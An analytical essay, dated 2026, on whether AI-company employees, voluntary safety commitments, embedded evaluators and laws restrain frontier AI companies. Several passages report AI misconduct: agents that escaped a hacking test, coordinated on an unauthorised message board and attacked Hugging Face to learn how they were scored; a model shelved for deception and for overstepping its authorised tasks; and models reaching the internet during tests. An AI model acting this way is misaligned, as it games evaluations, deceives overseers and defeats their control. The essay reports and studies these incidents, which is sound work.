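Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that talks about the risks of AI but does little about the danger that its own models will turn against it. Ten of its employees take that danger seriously.

The ten can't delay a release or overrule anyone. Shlegeris thinks the most they can do is make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their safety measures have to take few resources and stay out of other people's way, or colleagues will remove them. They could still collect evidence that a model is dangerous, which might win them more support, and put basic safeguards on the models the company uses internally. Worried people outside the company would far outnumber them, and could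 help by doing research that the ten could apply on a small budget. Shlegeris concluded that having ten such people is much better than having none.

Several readers thought he had overestimated what the ten could do. He had imagined them with 3% of the company's computing power, though they would be only 1% of its 1,000 researchers. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed 0.3%, because a careless company would value this team's work less than anyone else's. He thought even 0.3% could support useful research. Shah's main objection was that the ten could do almost nothing useful without affecting other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time. He made a partial exception for checking afterwards what the company's own models had been doing.

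Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and a defender of the essay agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill. Another reader feared that the company would come to see people with these worries as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

Shlegeris's argument is strongest at the companies where worried people least want to work. He usually advises them not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, but he doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, which has many. An eleventh safety researcher at a careless company may matter more than an additional one at a careful company, where the job is more pleasant and most colleagues already share the same concerns.

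### Should a worried person take the job?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has advertised jobs at AI companies for years, and its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes a case for some of them. Safety researchers at these companies can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can. Good practices can also spread between companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

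The main argument against working at an AI company is that most jobs there, including some safety jobs, speed up the development of dangerous AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also better products. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of such research reduces risk overall. It advises against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture.

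Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict AI companies, thinks even their safety jobs do harm. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen (2024) argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with the complexity of what their colleagues build, while their methods help the company sell it. Ellen also argued that managers under competitive pressure can move these researchers to other work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

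One reader argued that if a worried person turns down a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will reassure politicians anyway. Ellen answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" in the jobs.

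Ellen is right that a joint refusal would send a message that one person's refusal can't. But politicians might not notice, because much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot follow instructions looks like safety research to a layperson, and most of the people who do it would stay.

80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen in early 2024 and said even non-safety jobs at AI companies could be the best step for some of its readers. It became more cautious that summer after a series of departures from OpenAI and cut its OpenAI job listings to information security and direct safety work. In the August 2024 version of its article, it warned of "a risk of doing substantial harm" and recommended avoiding work whose primary effect is to speed up AI.

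By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also addressing people who already worked at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led governance work there, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving, so the examples are better evidence that an AI company is a good place to learn than that employees can change it from inside.

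### Estimating one person's effect

Much of this disagreement is about what would happen if the worried person stayed away. The estimate has several parts, all measured in units of harm:

*net effect = (own safety work − own speed-up) − r × (replacement's safety work − replacement's speed-up) − good given up elsewhere*

Here *r* is the share of a replacement's work that the company loses by hiring this person. It is 1 if the company had one vacancy and would certainly have filled it with someone else, and 0 if it would have left the job empty.

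Suppose a safety researcher would prevent 10 units of harm at an AI company and cause 3 by speeding up development, for a net benefit of 7. The next candidate would prevent 6 and cause 3, for a net benefit of 3. The researcher could have prevented 2 units of harm in a job elsewhere. If *r* is 1, the researcher does 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 units of good by taking the job.

An engineer who trains larger models would cause 8 units of harm and prevent 1 by speaking up in meetings, for a net −7. The replacement would cause 7 and prevent none, also a net −7. When *r* is 1, these cancel out, and the engineer does only the 2 units of harm that come from giving up other work. When *r* is 0.5, the engineer does 5.5 units of harm. The engineer's excuse depends almost entirely on the belief that somebody else would have done the same work.

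80,000 Hours considers that belief weak. A company that picks one applicant over another probably expects better work from the first, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest AI companies are short of skilled people, so an extra recruit adds to the total work they do.

The speed-up is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers brings dangerous AI forward by a year. An average researcher then accounts for about nine hours of that year. A good safety researcher could reasonably think their work is worth more than nine hours of everyone else's preparation. Someone who makes training more efficient may account for weeks, and would have to do much more good to make up for the lost time.

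Faster AI development might help in some circumstances. 80,000 Hours notes that a delay now could let computing power accumulate and make later progress more sudden, and that an unusually responsible company might keep careless ones out by moving faster. But staff at every leading company can believe that theirs is the responsible one, and they can't all be right.

Pay makes it harder to judge these things fairly. Shares often reward people for staying, and some stay longer than they think they should, which is why people call such pay "golden handcuffs". Colleagues' opinions also influence their judgment. A modest bias can change the answer. If the invented safety researcher would prevent only 7 units of harm rather than 10, taking the job does 1 unit of net harm. It would help to follow Leon Sullivan's approach to companies in South Africa and decide before joining what would be a reason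 to resign, and by when.

### Protests at Google

The best-known staff victory at an AI company came in 2018, after Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

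Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the Maven protest as evidence that AI workers can change what their employers do. The protest did change what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so it reduced harm only to the extent that Google would have done the work faster or better. Google's principles were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. In February 2025, after almost seven years, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI.

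Protests over Project Nimbus were less successful. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Workers at both companies published an anonymous letter asking their employers to cancel it because they feared the services would be used against Palestinians. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California. Google had the police remove them, fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

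Nimbus was worth far more than Google's first Maven contract and drew fewer protesters. After a wave of layoffs in the technology industry, managers also had less reason to fear that staff would leave. Reis points to reports that big AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from their employees.

Microsoft staff had partial success in a similar dispute. They had protested against the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. As at Polaroid, the company acted because there was evidence that a clear rule had been broken, after years of objections had failed.

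### The contracts OpenAI had to drop

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kokotajlo had left in April and refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper then revealed the terms in Vox. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not tell anyone that the agreement existed. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

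This was a quick and complete win, partly because the documents left little to dispute and giving in required little of OpenAI. It changed who could speak about the company but did not restore the safety team.

The next month, thirteen people, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter about the remaining obstacles. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

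Once free to speak, former staff became useful witnesses. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court to let them support a legal challenge to OpenAI's plan to remove its business from its nonprofit parent's control. They said OpenAI's leaders had used that control as a selling point to recruits. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had power over the restructuring, probably deserve more credit for this than the former staff.

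### Petitions and resignations in 2026

In February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and published the letter he had written to colleagues explaining why. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, announcing her decision in an essay for The New York Times, and that two co-founders left xAI.

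A much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, a week after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

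Few senior people at the leading companies had signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause. This time, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition from their official accounts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against it the same day, although his chief scientist had signed it. Some critics suspected that the leading companies were losing ground and wanted to change the rules.

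The petition asked nothing of the employers, and it put little pressure on any chief executive who signed it. It may have mattered more for what employees learned about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An OpenAI researcher who privately wanted to slow down could now see that 394 people at the company had signed.

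On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares by leaving, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report. Giving up the shares made it hard to accuse him of acting for money.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger could apparently say this and keep his job. Some other companies might not let a safety researcher give more interviews after saying this in one.

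Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo (2026) points out in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei may well have been sincere, but the plan suggests that Coxon did not change Anthropic's main course. George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War were similarly heard but not followed.

Coxon had more effect outside the company. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little interest, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. New York's city council was quicker. Its speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while members considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic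 researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Four days after Coxon resigned, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. The timing suggests the uproar helped, though the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to look for outside approval.

### Three firings

Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had coined "pacing", the word the July petition made popular. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* includes OpenAI's response to their claim that the firings would frighten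 other safety staff.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and denied leaking to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can check it. Both said they had followed the rules in place at the time. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and said she reported it within minutes.

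Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Korbak and Balesni's jobs required them to talk to people outside the company. Whoever is right, colleagues with similar jobs now have to guess how much they may say, and cautious ones will say less.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned at about the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his Atlantic essay, which argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

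### What staff can threaten, and for how long

The strongest display of employee power at an AI company had little to do with safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board gave in within five days. Many employees trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. They also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of staff shares depended on the company's survival.

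Almost everyone had signed, and another employer had offered to hire them all. Worried safety staff have had neither advantage. Reis cites research that attributes AI workers' bargaining power to scarce talent and a shared culture, but scarcity protects some workers more than others. A company can still sell its products after losing its safety team, but it may fall behind if it loses the people who train its models, such as Coxon. Colleagues and journalists may also find an engineer's fears harder to dismiss than those of safety staff, whose job is to look for risks.

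Staff at different companies can support one another, as employees of Anthropic's rivals did when it fought the Pentagon in court. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. It does not protect a post on X or a message to an outside evaluator, so it would have helped Coxon little, and perhaps Korbak little as well.

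Automation could weaken employees' influence. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI models can do a researcher's work, the researcher's resignation hurts the company less. One reader of Shlegeris imagined a company eventually running its most dangerous project with a tiny trusted group. Such a company would have fewer people who could refuse to take part, and fewer witnesses.

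The firings at OpenAI don't show that automation has already reduced employees' influence, since Google fired its Nimbus protesters before AI could do much of their work. For a while, automation might even give the remaining researchers more influence, if each of them supervises work that used to take a whole team.

Automation may also help staff who want to do safety work rather than threaten to leave. Ten people with thousands of AI agents could test and monitor far more than ten people alone. But the agents run on the company's computers, and managers would decide how much computing power the ten people got. The difference between 3% of the company's computing power and 0.3% would therefore matter much more than it did when Shlegeris and Shah argued about it.

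Staff who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to use it now, on changes that will last after they lose it. Korbak and colleagues, for example, urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. They said they feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, did include METR.

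## Do AI companies keep the safety agreements they make?

The auditing promise that Korbak and his colleagues wanted OpenAI to keep was voluntary, as most AI safety agreements have been. Companies have kept some of these promises, rewritten others before keeping them became burdensome, and failed to deliver at least one they had widely advertised.

### Committees with the industry on them

Before AI companies made promises about particular models, they sat on committees that wrote principles. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to draft ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of four ethicists in the group, helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The list included autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens.

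In April 2019 Metzinger wrote in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that industry members had objected to the phrase "red lines", and that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". The published guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that companies organise ethical debates to delay laws. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

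The European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned some kinds of social scoring, though it exempts military uses. Industry had softened a guideline but couldn't keep the ban out of the law. The guidelines may have helped bring about the ban, since the Commission drew on them when it wrote the law.

In October 2020, the digital rights group Access Now resigned from a similar body, the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to work out good practice with civil society groups. Access Now left because it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the partnership was unlikely to support because its members sold the technology.

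### Grading the White House promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to make eight commitments on AI, and nine more companies had signed by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

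Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for a question only if its publications showed that it had done what the question asked.

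The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores are best read as a measure of how much the companies were willing to disclose. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and some of the eleven hardly develop models. Scores can also be too high, because a company that describes its safety work well gets the point even if the work is poor.

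The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. A company that already tested its models in 2022 could score well without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment within, for example, six months, and say which of those things they did only because of the commitment. They also wanted future commitments to specify what would count as keeping them. The original wording was so loose that the first seven signatories' promises covered only models more powerful than any yet released.

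The one-page White House Accord of September 2026 followed little of this advice, but it does provide for outside evaluators. This is an improvement on 2023 because someone other than the company might now see whether the promised controls exist.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a measurable safety promise in July 2023, when it said it would give its new team on controlling superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the month OpenAI broke up the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

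The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year. If OpenAI's yearly supply doubled each year, the team's share would have been 5% in the first year and well under 1% in the fourth. OpenAI never published how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not check the figure and had to wait for disappointed employees to talk to a journalist.

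### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state the level at which the company considered a model's risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

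Companies mostly kept the part of the promise that required them to publish a document. Most of the leading American companies published one by the deadline. xAI produced only a draft, which it didn't finish until August, and several smaller signatories published nothing in time.

It is harder to say whether the companies followed the documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found little evidence that outside checks covered companies' compliance with their own safety frameworks. Companies did hire outsiders to test what particular models could do, but these tests can't show whether a manager overrode a safety committee or whether anyone would notice a researcher copying a model's weights.

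Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditors who report to the board, like those that banks and listed companies already have. Checks on how a company makes decisions would be cheaper than tests of models and would stay accurate for longer, because committees change less often than models. But the auditors would be company staff or contractors, so the public would still depend on the board to act.

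Outsiders have tried to enforce the Seoul promises. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them, because Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The promises were worded so vaguely that both sides could believe they were right.

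### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further than anything agreed in Seoul. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause training if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework and can rewrite it at any time.

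Some of the later commitments were worded so loosely that they were hard to break. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of an earlier revision, quotes Anthropic as saying that by the time its models reached a checkpoint for working autonomously, it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" a certain security standard. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this commitment, because it only had to aim to be close.

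The policy did affect a release in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards that the policy called for. But it kept its promise partly by narrowing the security standard about a week earlier, so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights from certain skilled insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to stop while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy said Anthropic would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company can nearly always find a reason to doubt at least one of those conditions, and the decision belongs to the people who stand to lose from stopping.

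Anthropic replaced the old rule with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Some of the goals are specific. In February it set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed this work itself by comparing the system with its own reward programmes for outsiders.

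Outsiders have reviewed some of the risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. In April, according to Signal and Syntax (2026), a revision gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones.

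Anthropic paused anyway on 30 November, putting off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve its security and the models' behaviour, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Amodei could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

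So a company without a pause rule can still pause. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, but Anthropic was under pressure. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that the share price rose about 7% after Anthropic announced the decision. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the excuse that investors won't tolerate any delay.

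The old rule would still have been useful, because staff and evaluators could have cited it to accuse Anthropic of a breach, as the *Boston Globe* could with Polaroid's promise on South Africa. Now they can only say that they themselves would have paused for longer.

### What government testers found

Governments have no such rule to cite either, but their testing agreements have produced some of the clearest results. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not given Britain's institute that access. Formal agreements with the American institute followed in August 2024, and the two institutes jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models by the end of the year.

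In September 2025 both companies described what the testers had found. The American institute had discovered that an attacker could take over a session of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer for the customer, and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Testers also found a general way to get past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned them.

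It seems very likely that the access caused these repairs, because the companies had missed the flaws and acted as soon as they heard about them. They also had a strong reason to act, since a hijacked product drives away customers. Similarly, the chemical industry's voluntary programme seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution. The agreements did not let either institute block a release, so they offer less protection when a problem would take months to fix or would mostly harm other people.

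### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the company works. In October 2026 Anthropic therefore gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced four embedded assessors a month later. Its terms vary by assessor, and its terms with Transluce are public in some detail.

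| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic invited METR to assess risk | The two agreed a scope, and OpenAI approves each person |
| Who pays | No fee; Anthropic gives free use of its models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What evaluators see | Internal tools and data, and interviews with staff | A few models, at least one of them unreleased, and their raw reasoning |
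| What the company can hold back | Non-public information; METR may disclose that this happened | Non-public information; results on unreleased models stay private |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can dictate an evaluator's conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, which can matter a great deal because a warning is much less useful after a release.

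METR's first report from inside Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows what this kind of access can reveal. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, conducted about fifteen interviews, and studied figures on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

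METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but it made the acceleration sound smaller than Anthropic's staff thought it might be, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

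Readers could not check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Earlier METR reports omitted less. Lucas Sato, explaining what METR had cut from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said much the same about nearly everything the four companies withheld. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

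The subject probably explains most of the difference. A company can reveal how a released model behaves in a test without telling competitors much, but the speed of its research and the reasons for it are trade secrets. As evaluators study the causes of the risk more closely, the public may be able to check less of what they write.

Money seems a smaller threat to METR's independence. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR still needs the companies' permission to do its most important work, which could tempt it to be lenient. There is little sign of this so far, since it criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and was working inside the company by August.

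Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes models that reached the open internet during outside tests, and attributes this more to how the tests were set up than to the models. Anthropic now requires testing partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

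### What made OpenAI stop

In 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate a serious failure, stopped some training and shelved a model, all steps that safety campaigners had wanted for years. Each could have resulted from an agreement, an internal policy or public embarrassment.

The failure was the Hugging Face break-in in July, which began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. On 28 July METR published a list of the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. OpenAI then gave METR access, and METR published its findings in August.

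METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers, so a company that had only guarded the answers more closely would have missed the main problem.

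OpenAI probably agreed to an investigation because of the public exposure. The agents had attacked another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter secret. But METR could work quickly partly because it had gained expertise and contacts from earlier deals, under which it had evaluated OpenAI's models and taken part in the pilot study that spring.

On 18 August Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules and pause some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. The old rules did little to bring this about. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Staff had apparently seen the danger, but the company acted only after the damage was public.

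OpenAI paused a second time on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and did not resume training or evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that this training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This time OpenAI stopped before an outside company had been attacked, so it looks more like the company was following a policy. But the pause came two months after a public scandal, when OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another. California did not sue the company over the break-in until November, so the lawsuit could not have caused either pause.

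The best evidence that internal policy can restrain an AI company is the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

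OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after measuring the model against the company's own standard, even though no outside evaluator had the power to stop the release and the public didn't know about the model's faults. This decision is the best evidence so far that a frontier company's safety policy can override its commercial plans. However, OpenAI gave up fairly little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also says it made its requirements stricter during this period, so the summer's embarrassment may have contributed to the decision too.

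Public exposure therefore played some part in nearly all of these decisions, but it could not have brought them about alone. Journalists could not have discovered the agents' message board, and protesters outside OpenAI's office could not have known that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive. People with access found the problems, and a company that feared bad press was more willing to listen to them.

### Safety-washing

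Critics have adapted Metzinger's phrase to accuse AI companies of "safety-washing", which means using small or showy safety measures to look responsible while carrying on much as before. Evaluators can unintentionally contribute to this. In 2024, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had to explain publicly that METR did not officially oversee the leading companies, as people had begun to assume.

Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them from the Center for AI Safety, found in 2024 that scores on many popular safety tests rose with a model's general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

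Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the companies' fullest reply. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety methods that others can copy and by attracting talented people with its good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes.

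The argument for a race to the top is plausible in part, but the race seems to spread undemanding safety practices much better than demanding ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety policies after Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI announced embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did. These measures burden a company far less than stopping would. No competitor matched Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic then dropped the promise because competitors were not stopping.

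Research also suggests that ordinary safety and ethics work inside technology companies is more than a show. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, most of them based on interviews with the people who do this work. It found that the work had become more professional and routine since 2019, but that many staff still lacked training and their managers' support. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, so they know the work well but have some stake in it. They suggest that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build up the teams that do this work, which fits the evidence from the chemical industry that firms restrain themselves when they expect a law.

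Amodei's own proposals show how far a company will go voluntarily. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Nolan reports that Anthropic will try out a wait of only 14 days.

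## What has bargaining over AI laws gained and lost?

A law could make every frontier company wait before using a powerful model to build the next one, so none would have to wait alone. But companies bargain over laws as well as promises. Legislators usually publish their drafts, so anyone can compare a bill before and after companies bargained over it.

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As it stood that summer, the bill would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million training a model to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and pay for an outside audit every year. A new state agency would have overseen these developers, and the attorney general could have sued a company over poor precautions before any harm occurred.

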